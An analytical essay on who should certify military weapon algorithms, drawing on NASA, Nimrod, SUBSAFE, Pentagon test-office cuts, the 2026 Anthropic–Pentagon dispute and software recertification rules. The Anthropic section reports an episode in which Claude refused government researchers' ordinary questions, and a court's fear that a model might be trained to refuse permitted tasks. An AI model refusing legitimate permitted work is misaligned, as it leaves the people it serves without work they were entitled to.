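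In 2020 NASA renamed its "dissenting opinion" process "formal dissent" because it thought the old name implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data. The change discourages vague complaints, but it could also silence people like the Columbia engineers, who lacked data because managers had refused to let them collect any. A tester who suspects that a recognition model fails in fog, but has no budget to test it there, would be in the same position.

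NASA's formal technical authority had existed for almost two decades by 2024, but it did not prevent a serious failure of judgement that year. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*, engineers discovered a helium leak and a design weakness in Boeing's Starliner capsule shortly before its first flight with a crew. NASA and Boeing launched it anyway, and several thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station. After weeks of debate, they chose the cautious option and returned the capsule empty because they decided it was not safe enough to bring the two astronauts home. An internal review and NASA's safety advisory panel later criticised the agency's decisions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists gaps in the capsule's qualification and cultural problems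 among the findings. In a NASA statement, the current administrator, Jared Isaacman, said, "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space."

NASA (2026) announced another reorganisation in May. The associate administrator, who oversees the field centre directors, now also serves as chief engineer, while the directorates that run missions report to the administrator. This keeps the engineering and mission chains separate below the administrator and gives the chief engineer a higher rank. But responsibility for the field centres leaves the chief engineer less time for engineering disputes, so the deputy may matter more. Christina Koch, an engineer who flew around the Moon on Artemis II this year, became acting deputy chief engineer on 1 November (Dodson, 2026).

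### Nimrod and the duty holders

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped during or after the refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

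BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 for a Ministry of Defence project team. The technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "riddled with errors". BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and QinetiQ had endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

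QinetiQ was a separate company with no part in building the aircraft, so its check was formally independent. That independence made no difference, because QinetiQ did not examine the evidence and the project team did not insist that it should. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, which had distracted the ministry from airworthiness.

Britain responded by creating the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. It writes the rules for military flying, decides on exemptions, certifies aircraft designs, and audits the people who fly and maintain them. It belongs to the Ministry of Defence but is outside the management chains for buying and operating aircraft. Since 2015 it has been part of a wider Defence Safety Authority.

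The reform also made particular commanders answerable for risk to life. The senior duty holder is usually the head of the service. An operating duty holder commands the relevant part of the force, and a delivery duty holder, often the commander of an air station, is closest to the flying. Each must ensure that the risks of flying under their command are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who cannot do this must stop the activity or refer the risk upwards. Engineers in the project team remain responsible for judging whether the design is airworthy.

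This is almost the reverse of the American arrangement for weapons, in which acquisition officials accept the risk. If Britain applied the duty-holder system to the interceptor, the commander responsible for the busy depot would have to decide whether one wrong engagement every two months was tolerable, and be personally answerable for the decision. The commander knows the local air traffic and can change how the unit uses the weapon, but also has a mission to complete and may have no other defence against drones. Acquisition officials want to deliver the weapon and commanders want to use it, so neither are disinterested judges of its risks, which is a good reason to have someone else measure them.

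### Thresher and SUBSAFE

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), testimony to Congress after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, sets out the Navy's best explanation. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on condition that this did not delay the ship, and found 14 per cent substandard. If the sample was typical, more than 400 joints were bad. One or more probably failed and flooded the engine room. The reactor then shut down, and ice may have blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks. However, *H-019-3* (Cox, 2018), an official Navy history, notes that acoustic experts doubt that flooding came first,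 because sound recordings of the sinking contain no trace of a leak at that depth.

The Navy restricted how deep its submarines could dive, and within two months it had started a programme called SUBSAFE. The programme aims only to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure that the submarine can surface if water gets in. It covers only the structures and components needed for those two aims. Every piece of work on them must leave a record, such as a weld form or a pressure test signed by the worker, and without that record there is no certification, however good the work was.

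Three parts of NAVSEA share control. The technical authority owns the requirements and decides on exceptions. The programme manager is responsible for building or repairing the submarine to meet those requirements. A separate safety and quality office audits everyone, including NAVSEA headquarters. When the work is finished, the programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official, with the other two present and in agreement, and any of them can stop the process until the problem is resolved.

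When Sullivan testified, the programme executive officer for submarines certified new submarines. So the most admired example of independent technical authority let a programme official sign the certificate. The safeguard was that this official could not obtain a complete package without the agreement of engineers and auditors in separate organisations. Under the Navy's 2026 reform, an acquisition executive will sign, which is not troubling in itself. It matters more whether engineers who then work for that executive will still be able to refuse their agreement.

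SUBSAFE has also declined and recovered. Audits and incidents in the mid-1980s led the Navy to order a wider review of the programme, which was more than 20 years old and had never lost a certified submarine. The review found complacency "fostered by past success" and standards that people had begun to treat as goals. The Navy noticed the decline before anybody died from it, and might not have done so without auditors outside the programme offices.

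The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, comes closest to the split proposed for weapon algorithms. The fleet operates the reactors day to day, but within limits set by an independent technical division. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the rule of three, that record supports a claim of fewer than about one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. Naval Reactors also designs, builds and disposes of the reactors and trains their crews, so it is more involved than a detached inspector would be. Its director serves for at least eight years, much longer than most officers stay in a post.

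### How much the accident records prove

Sullivan counted 16 submarines lost to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then the Navy has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, and it was not SUBSAFE-certified. This comparison exaggerates SUBSAFE's effect, though it is the most impressive before-and-after comparison in the field.

Many of the early losses had causes that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. Cox lists collisions, groundings and a submarine driven ashore at night. The loss rate had also fallen before Thresher. Between the Second World War and April 1963, the Navy lost three submarines in service, or one every six years: Cochino to a fire and battery explosions, Stickleback to a collision, and Thresher. Only Thresher looks like the kind of accident SUBSAFE exists to prevent. Totals also depend on what counts as a loss. In 1969 USS Chopper lost power and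 plunged until its bow was at 1,011 feet, more than twice its test depth. It got home, but the Navy retired it four days later because of hull damage.

Three submarines were lost in the 18 years up to and including Thresher's loss, and one in the 55 years from then to 2018. If the danger had been the same every year, the chance that at least three of the four losses would fall in the first 18 years is, by a rough calculation, about 5 per cent. But counting Thresher biases the comparison, because its loss was used to choose the dividing date. Without Thresher, the chance is about 15 per cent. Submarines almost certainly did become safer, but the drop in losses alone could be luck, and we cannot tell from it how much was due to SUBSAFE rather than better hulls, better training or fewer risky voyages.

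Whether the loss of Scorpion is evidence for SUBSAFE depends on its cause, which the Navy's inquiries never settled. Cox notes that the original court listed a torpedo accident first, and Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would probably not have prevented the loss. An account in the Congressional Record (1999) describes leaking valves that restricted Scorpion to 300 feet, 200 feet less than the limit for submarines awaiting SUBSAFE work. The loss is not evidence either way if a torpedo caused it, but it would be good evidence for SUBSAFE if flooding did, because Scorpion was the only submarine lost after 1963 and had not received the programme's full protection.

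The shuttle record is weaker evidence. NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights up to and including Columbia's last, and none in the 22 flights after that. Even at the old rate of loss, there was about a 68 per cent chance that all 22 would return. The British case offers even less evidence, because the Royal Air Force retired the Nimrod MR2, the type that had caught fire, just as the new authority opened. Fatal accidents continued in other aircraft, including a 2012 collision between two Tornado jets off Scotland that killed three airmen.

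Comparing organisations in the same period can avoid some of these problems. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, checks rockets for the US Air Force and is free of cost and schedule pressure. Before a launch, it tells the programme office by letter whether it has verified that the rocket is ready. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches with this check, against 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. The Board attributed the low rate to Aerospace's involvement, but the figures are not adjusted for differences in the rockets' age, design or budget. A buyer willing to pay for independent verification probably pays for other precautions too.

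### What separated the working checks from the paper ones

Accident counts provide little evidence, so investigators' findings about these organisations are more useful. NASA had safety offices before Columbia was lost, and the Nimrod had an independent adviser, but neither arrangement prevented an accident. Comparing them with checks that did catch problems suggests that a few features matter more than having a separate safety unit.

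| Feature | Where it was missing | Where it was present |
|---|---|---|
| Control of waivers | The Shuttle Program waived its own requirements | SUBSAFE's technical authority decides on exceptions, which are rare |
| Money from elsewhere | NASA's programmes paid for their own safety staff | NASA now funds technical authorities separately |
| Audit of the checkers | Nobody made QinetiQ read the evidence on the Nimrod | SUBSAFE auditors exposed the decline of the 1980s |
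| A route to the top | Engineers' emails about the foam never reached Columbia's mission managers | The dispute over STS-121 reached the administrator |

Control of waivers probably matters most, because managers facing a deadline usually ask for repeated exceptions to a safety standard rather than openly abolish it. If each exception looks reasonable and nobody outside the programme keeps count, the total can reach 3,233.

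Independent funding is the feature of technical authority that organisations promise most easily and find hardest to maintain. Investigators criticised the funding of NASA's safety staff in 1990 and again in 2003, and the Navy's warrant holders still depend on programmes for some of their money. Independent officials also need money for their own experts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that safety staff who challenged the shuttle programme in a meeting almost always faced people with more information and more analysts. An official who has to borrow the programme's data and engineers can do little except agree or complain. Even SUBSAFE's staffing was not secure, and Sullivan worried in 2003 that staff cuts would soon leave NAVSEA with too few engineers to oversee submarine work.

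This evidence comes from a handful of cases, and investigators who know that an accident happened tend to find the organisation at fault. Some programmes surely waived their own requirements for years without an accident, but no board of inquiry wrote about them.

### Hulls, airframes and algorithms

The Navy, NASA and British military aviation gave authority over mature standards to people who understood them. Engineers knew in 1963 what a sound pipe joint was, even if the shipyard had not produced enough of them. But a weapon's recognition software often has no agreed standard, such as a maximum error rate over woodland, that a technical authority could refuse to waive.

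Another difference is that SUBSAFE judges safety mainly by fixed rules, and a joint that passes inspection will hold at a known pressure. A learned classifier that passes its tests gives no such assurance, and an enemy, unlike the sea, will look for its mistakes.

The contrast is only partial, because SUBSAFE's own standards were far from settled at the start. The Navy changed its submarine safety criterion 37 times in 11 years before turning the result into a manual in 1974. Putting someone in charge of a standard is one way to help it mature. While the engineers learned, the Navy limited how deep uncertified submarines could go, which is close to the stepwise certification that Wojton and colleagues proposed for autonomous weapons.

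SUBSAFE's narrow scope also transfers well. The programme does not certify that a submarine will succeed in its mission, or even that it is safe from fire. A comparable programme for autonomous weapons could cover only the functions that keep a mistake from spreading: the abort command, the arming logic, and the limits on area and time. Engineers can write firm requirements for these functions. Software need not be an obstacle in itself, since the Navy already applies SUBSAFE to submarines that steer by computer. The certificate would have to state clearly that it did not cover target recognition, or commanders would assume that it did.

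Two other strengths of the older systems would be difficult to reproduce. Sullivan told Congress that many submarine designers and senior managers go to sea on the trials of the boats they have built, so they share the danger of their mistakes. When a weapon misidentifies a target, the victims are usually people other than its designers. Mistakes are also harder to detect. Everybody knows when a submarine fails to surface, but a loitering munition that destroys a lorry behind enemy lines may be recorded as having destroyed a launcher. NAVSEA learns from near misses as well as disasters, and near misses are far more common. An authority for weapon algorithms could do the same only if somebody checked what the weapon had hit in each strike, including those that appeared successful.

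## Who should hold technical authority over weapon algorithms?

In the organisations whose technical checks worked, the checkers controlled waivers, had funding that programmes could not withdraw, and could take disputes to the organisation's leaders. A defence ministry that wanted such checks on weapon algorithms would have to choose who should make them. For the interceptor at the fuel depot, five candidates are plausible: the Army's civilian engineers, a civilian office that answers to the defence secretary and the legislature, the Army's uniformed testers, the company that wrote the recognition software, and outside auditors.

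| Candidate | Independence | Expertise | Access to data | Power to stop a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian engineers in a service | Low if programmes employ or fund them | Strong on design | Good, through the programme | Strong where they control waivers |
| Civilian office above the services | High from the services, low from the defence secretary | Broad, but thin on any one weapon | Good on paper, if it has staff to use it | Can delay a weapon, but seldom forbid it |
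| Uniformed test agency | Separate from the programme, but not from the service | Strong on realistic use | Runs the trials itself | Advises the service's leaders |
| Developer | Low, because it sells the product | Best knowledge of the model | Has the training data, but may not see the weapon in use | Can refuse to sell |
| Outside auditor | High, unless the audited body pays | Varies | Only what a law or contract provides | Little beyond publicity |

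Engineers inside a service are close to the design and can be powerful, but the service's leaders can reorganise them. The US Navy is moving most technical authority from its engineering commands to the executives who deliver its weapons.

Uniformed testers know how soldiers really use equipment. They work apart from the programme office, but they belong to the service that wants the weapon and depend on that service for their next posting. They also tend to join programmes late. In December 2025 GAO, Congress's audit office, made 13 recommendations on weapon testing, including that testers help shape a programme's acquisition strategy from the start. If testers first see the interceptor when its design is finished, they can report that it fails over woodland, but a new camera may be unaffordable by then.

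The response to GAO's advice shows the limits of an outside auditor's role. The Department of Defense agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five. Eight months later, according to critics in Congress, neither the department nor the services had carried out any of them.

### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

The main American example of a civilian office above the services is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. In a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), members of the two armed services committees trace the office to scandals over poor testing. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The services had been judging weapons they wanted to buy, and Congress wanted a second opinion from someone with no stake in the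 purchase.

The president nominates the director of the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office and the Senate confirms the choice, as MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* notes. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The office deals mainly with validation.

The strongest powers of the Defense Department's director of operational test and evaluation concern timing. Under US law, a service may not begin operational testing of a major weapon until the director has approved the test plan in writing. The department may not begin full-rate production until the director has reported to the secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The law also generally bars the manufacturer's employees from conducting these tests.

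The director cannot forbid the purchase. If the director reports that a weapon does not work, the secretary can still order full production once Congress has received the report. Weapons from early production batches may reach troops before the report is written. But the office has much more power than an adviser, because it can insist on evidence and make a bad decision embarrassing.

Small autonomous weapons may escape even this oversight. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the office must by law oversee programmes above certain cost thresholds and any others that the director or the secretary designates. The Bumblebee contract was worth $5.2 million, far below those thresholds, so the office would have to oversee a drone like it only if one of them designated it. The thresholds made sense when dangerous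 weapons were usually expensive, but they are a poor guide to the danger of a cheap drone whose software one company can copy into thousands of others.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with at most one senior executive. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cited an internal review that had identified "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" hindering the rapid delivery of the best weapons. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

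Sources differ on how many civilians worked there before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO's count of 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while a defence official told DefenseScoop there were 82 civilians. The cut therefore removed between 63 and 76 per cent of the civilian staff.

There is a respectable case for a smaller office. Developmental testers and the service's own operational testers already test each major weapon, and another layer of review can add months without finding anything new. GAO's audit of the cuts, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that they had streamlined some processes. The office also had fewer programmes to oversee, with the number falling from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its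 own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled.

The list of programmes shrank much less than the staff did. On GAO's figures, the office went from about 2.5 programmes per civilian employee to almost six, and some of those employees are administrators. The officers who assess individual weapons told auditors that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They believed this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. These officers have an interest in a larger office, but their warning is plausible. It would be hard to confirm, since an undocumented shortfall shows up only when somebody uses the weapon.

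One gap in expertise was in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving an enemy's sensors. An office with too few specialists in this field can approve a test plan for the interceptor and overlook the decoys that would defeat its software.

The order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. For about two months, the remaining staff had trouble accessing the data they were supposed to assess. GAO has since asked Congress to consider whether the department needs its own data repository. A technical authority for algorithms would need one even more, because it would have to compare each software version's results with those of earlier versions.

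The office lost standing as well as staff when Hegseth's order removed its senior civilian deputies. GAO said the deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. They had also kept the office running between administrations. An officer who is right about a weapon's flaws may still lose the argument to a general if nobody close to the general's rank will make the case.

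Congress tried to limit the damage through the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to perform the office's legal duties. In August 2026 the critics wrote that the department was not meeting this requirement and had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts. They added that by 31 July the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The removal may matter as much as the lost staff, because the office's power rests largely on publicity.

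As of February 2026 the office also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" pathway, a fast track for prototypes and rapid fielding. Its staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. In June 2026 the office was still analysing how its workforce matched its workload, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the director has enough authority over staffing. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that Amy Henninger, the nominee for director, told senators she would review their requests to add programmes but did not commit to accepting them all. The office kept its legal powers through the summer of 2026 but had far fewer people to exercise them.

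### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The developer understands its own model better than any government tester, which is a reason to let it say what the model is fit for. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tested the limits of that argument. Claude is a general-purpose language model, while the interceptor's software is built specifically to recognise targets, but both raise the same question of who may judge them.

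According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

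Anthropic's argument about weapons mainly concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude's training and testing did not make it safe for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He said the company based its limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

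The Pentagon replied that the government decides which lawful uses to make of its tools. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" the department. The objection is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can summon a defence secretary, but neither can do much about a company's board. A commander who plans around a tool also needs to know that its supplier will not withdraw it halfway through. If every supplier of software, engines and ammunition could rule out particular missions, many companies would share control over military operations.

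A lawful use of a weapon can still be unreliable, though. Using an interceptor over woodland may be lawful but a mistake, because its software cannot detect drones against trees. The Pentagon's demand settled who may decide on a use, but not whether Claude would work in it. The department has its own procedures for checking that, including the tests and senior review under Directive 3000.09. It could have told Anthropic that those procedures, rather than the contract, would keep an unready model out of a weapon. But the department had just cut its independent test office by more than half, which would have made that answer less convincing.

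Anthropic's restriction was also too broad to serve as a technical certificate, which would list conditions and error rates. It covered a whole class of warfare, so it applied equally to a model that helps defend an empty field and one that hunts lorries on a busy road. In the company's defence, a certifier can withhold a certificate without producing an error rate, because a lack of evidence of safety is reason enough. But the company also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values and its founding purpose. That is a legitimate reason for refusing to sell something, but it is not a finding about reliability, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the refusal rested on values and how much on concerns about reliability.

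Even a purely technical judgement by Anthropic would have been incomplete. The company could not directly see how the department used Claude, and its restrictions were only contractual, with no technical means to enforce them. It could assess the model itself, but not how the model would perform when soldiers used it with real sensors against an enemy.

The usual worry about developers is that they will overstate what their products can do, so Anthropic's warning against a use that a large customer wanted is more credible than a sales claim, though a reputation for caution can also be worth money. The warning did not stop the Pentagon from looking for other suppliers. A customer with several suppliers to choose from will tend to choose the one that objects least, so a developer's refusal is a weak safeguard even when the developer is right.

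### What the courts have decided

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. A formal determination followed on 3 March. It relied on two statutes, and the challenges to them went to different courts.

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process, and misused a procurement law meant to prevent sabotage. The government had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

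The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of military AI supplies during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the outcome depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract.

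The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the statute in the California case requires a hostile motive, while the D.C. majority read the statute in its case as requiring only a reasonable fear of unreliability. The dissenting judge thought both statutes required malice. The findings about Claude are also compatible, because a company that cannot access a deployed model can still train refusals into the next version.

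The D.C. majority relied partly on an occasion when Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, which it treated as evidence of a risk to operations. Lin considered what was apparently the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and treated the refusals as a fault that Anthropic had dealt with promptly. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

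Seventeen former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its Anthropic ruling. They argued that developers will avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would.

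Neither court gave developers a right to decide how the military uses their products. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose another AI vendor, so Anthropic's victory lets it refuse a sale and speak about its reasons, but not impose its judgement on the buyer. The disagreement is over how severely the government may punish a supplier that refuses.

### New rules for suppliers

The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, dealt with the same problem through contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year where national security requires one, but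 must report it to two presidential assistants within 30 days.

The rule on modifications would help any technical authority, because a certificate for version 4.2 of the interceptor's software is useless if the manufacturer, even in good faith, can replace that version with 4.3 overnight.

The rule on disabling is more awkward. Suppose the manufacturer discovers after delivery that the software mistakes a certain medical helicopter for a drone. Under the memorandum, the manufacturer must not be able to switch the software off, so it has to persuade the government to act. That is defensible, since a unit under attack might prefer a flawed interceptor to none, but it works only if someone in government has the duty to receive such warnings and the power to act on them. The published memorandum does not require suppliers to report flaws and does not name an official to receive the reports.

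The Trump administration's memorandum on national security AI supports government testers by calling for standard methods of testing AI for national security and a plan that includes an AI test range. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, welcomes this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, noting that the Biden administration had assigned voluntary testing of advanced models to a civilian standards body. He adds that the memorandum does not settle who may set limits on lawful use, and thinks that Congress should. Congress could plausibly prohibit a category of weapon, but it could not decide whether a particular version of an algorithm is good enough.

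### Britain's senior officers for AI

The UK Ministry of Defence regulates military AI through JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Each major organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its projects have proper assurance. When a system passes from development to operational use, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. This fits the British practice of making commanders answer for risks to life.

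The policy gives every use of AI one of five risk ratings, which determine who must approve it:

- **Critical:** the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister.
- **Severe or major:** a ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments.
- **Moderate or minor:** the organisation itself, which may delegate the decision.

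AI that helps apply physical force gets special attention. A unit that finds a system behaving outside acceptable bounds must stop using it until people at the appropriate level have reviewed it.

The top level of this hierarchy is civilian, but JSP 936 does not separate technical from operational authority lower down. The head of the organisation and its duty holders take part in deciding who should be the senior officer, so the leaders who need a weapon can also be the ones responsible for assuring it. The policy says that large or risky projects "should" have an independent ethics check, but it uses "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements, so the check is optional.

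The ratings also have a weakness in that they reflect the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended. A loitering munition whose safety depended on an abort signal could get a mild rating before anybody had tested the signal under jamming, and that rating would keep the decision inside the organisation that wanted the munition.

The UK Ministry of Defence describes the policy as partly an "ideal end state", with many of the supporting tools unfinished. By the time the ministry published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), each organisation had nominated its senior officer, and an ethics panel with members from academia, industry and civil society had met ten times. The panel reviews draft policies and case studies, but its role is only advisory.

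Practice elsewhere is harder to assess. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, examines how Ukraine, the United States and Britain are speeding up their purchases of military AI. It finds that states are working more closely with suppliers, buying in shorter cycles and trying new ways to check that systems are safe and lawful. How those states carry out their promises of responsible use at the same time "remains difficult to establish", according to the study.

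Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states' existing legal and policy commitments require them to be able to test suppliers' claims independently. They also want governments to publish what they expect, including acceptable error rates and test protocols. A small state that buys the interceptor abroad may have no test range, no specialists and no access to the training data. Unless an ally shares its test results, the developer becomes that state's technical authority by default.

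### What civilian status adds

Proposals to split authority usually give the technical side to civilians. The best reason is that civilians in a separate office don't depend for promotion on a service that wants the weapon, as uniformed testers do. Civilians can also stay in a post longer than most officers, which matters because the software changes several times a year and somebody has to remember why the last version failed. A civilian office can also report to the legislature without going through the chain of command.

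Civilian status protects against pressure from generals but not from politicians. Hegseth, himself a civilian, could remove most of the test office's civilian staff with one memorandum. A series of admirals has run the Navy's reactor programme, and few technical authorities have been stronger. The director's long fixed term did more to protect the programme's independence than civilian status would have.

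A civilian engineer has no better claim than a colonel to decide how many wrong engagements are tolerable. If the aim is civilian control, someone who answers to the legislature should set that limit.

Civilians usually have less operational knowledge than soldiers. An engineer may design a careful trial at noon over a flat range, unaware of what soldiers at the depot would know, that hostile drones come at dusk, low over the treeline. Some information about the enemy is also classified, and GAO found that the test office's loss of secure workspace made classified work harder to oversee. Uniformed testers can supply much of this knowledge by helping to design the trials and running them, as long as they do not also decide whether the weapon has passed.

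Operational knowledge may not even be scarcer than technical knowledge. According to figures given to DefenseScoop, 12 of the test office's 94 people, about one in eight, were military before the cuts. Hegseth's order allows 15 out of 45, or one in three. The smaller office has a larger share of people with recent military experience, but its staff complain that it lacks technical specialists.

On balance, the strongest candidate is a civilian office above the services, with its staffing and its director's term fixed in law. Unlike the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, this office could refuse to certify a weapon for stated conditions. Among the other candidates, service engineers would analyse the design, uniformed testers would run the trials, outside auditors would check whether the office had read the evidence, and the developer would have to disclose every failure it knew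 about. If the office refused to certify the interceptor over woodland, the defence secretary could overrule it only in writing and with notice to Congress.

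## Can a separate certifier keep pace with software and war?

A separate certifier's certificates would soon be out of date. Within weeks, developers may change the certified software, or the enemy may change the conditions in which it operates. A separate certifier can work in wartime only if much of the old evidence still applies after each change and testers can quickly replace the rest.

### What ends a certificate

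Suppose the certificate covers version 4.2 of the interceptor's software against three types of small drone, in daylight with open sky behind them. Five kinds of change can undermine it.

| Change | Example | What the old tests no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | Developers retrain the software on pictures of drones against trees | Its error rates anywhere, including against open sky, because retraining can alter the whole model |
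| New software version | Engineers lower the confidence score at which the interceptor attacks | How often it attacks the wrong aircraft |
| New target set | The unit needs to stop a fourth type of drone | Whether the software recognises that type or confuses friendly drones with it |
| New place | The unit moves to a depot surrounded by woods | How it performs against that background and among that air traffic |
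| New countermeasure | The enemy repaints its drones or adds decoys | Any error rate that testers measured without the paint or decoys |

A certifier can require developers to report changes to the data or code, and commanders can report when they move a weapon to a new location. But the enemy can change its paint scheme without warning, and an interceptor can then start to miss even though its software is the same and its certificate still looks valid. Someone has to track the interceptor's results in the field to notice the problem.

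A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 should make software changes easier to trace. Software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and monitor the performance of AI-enabled systems in use (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. AI can write such a change in minutes, so human review may become the slowest step even before a separate certifier sees the result.

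### One update under Directive 3000.09

The depot's interceptor is exempt from senior review, but the loitering munition that hunts rocket launchers is not. Suppose the enemy starts hiding its launchers under canvas. The developers retrain the munition's software on pictures of covered launchers. They also add a function that makes the munition pull up and search again if it loses sight of its target during a dive.

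The Army must first decide whether the new version differs "substantially" from the one that passed senior review. The algorithms and the expected countermeasures have changed, but the missions, surroundings and targets have not. The US Department of Defense considers a difference substantial if it takes the weapon outside "the scope of what was previously approved", so the answer depends heavily on the wording of the first approval. Approval to use the munition against launchers "including camouflaged ones" would probably cover the update, but approval of only a named software version would not.

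Repeating both senior reviews is reasonable for a new model of munition but excessive for two weeks of retraining, so the Army has a strong incentive to call the update minor.

After a weapon's initial operational tests, testers must check that later changes, even minor ones, have not degraded its "critical safety features", using automated tools where feasible. The directive does not define that phrase. If the Army takes it to mean the abort command, the arming logic and the limits on time and area, an update could pass even if it makes the munition dive on lorries with canvas covers. Retraining on canvas-covered launchers could easily introduce that mistake.

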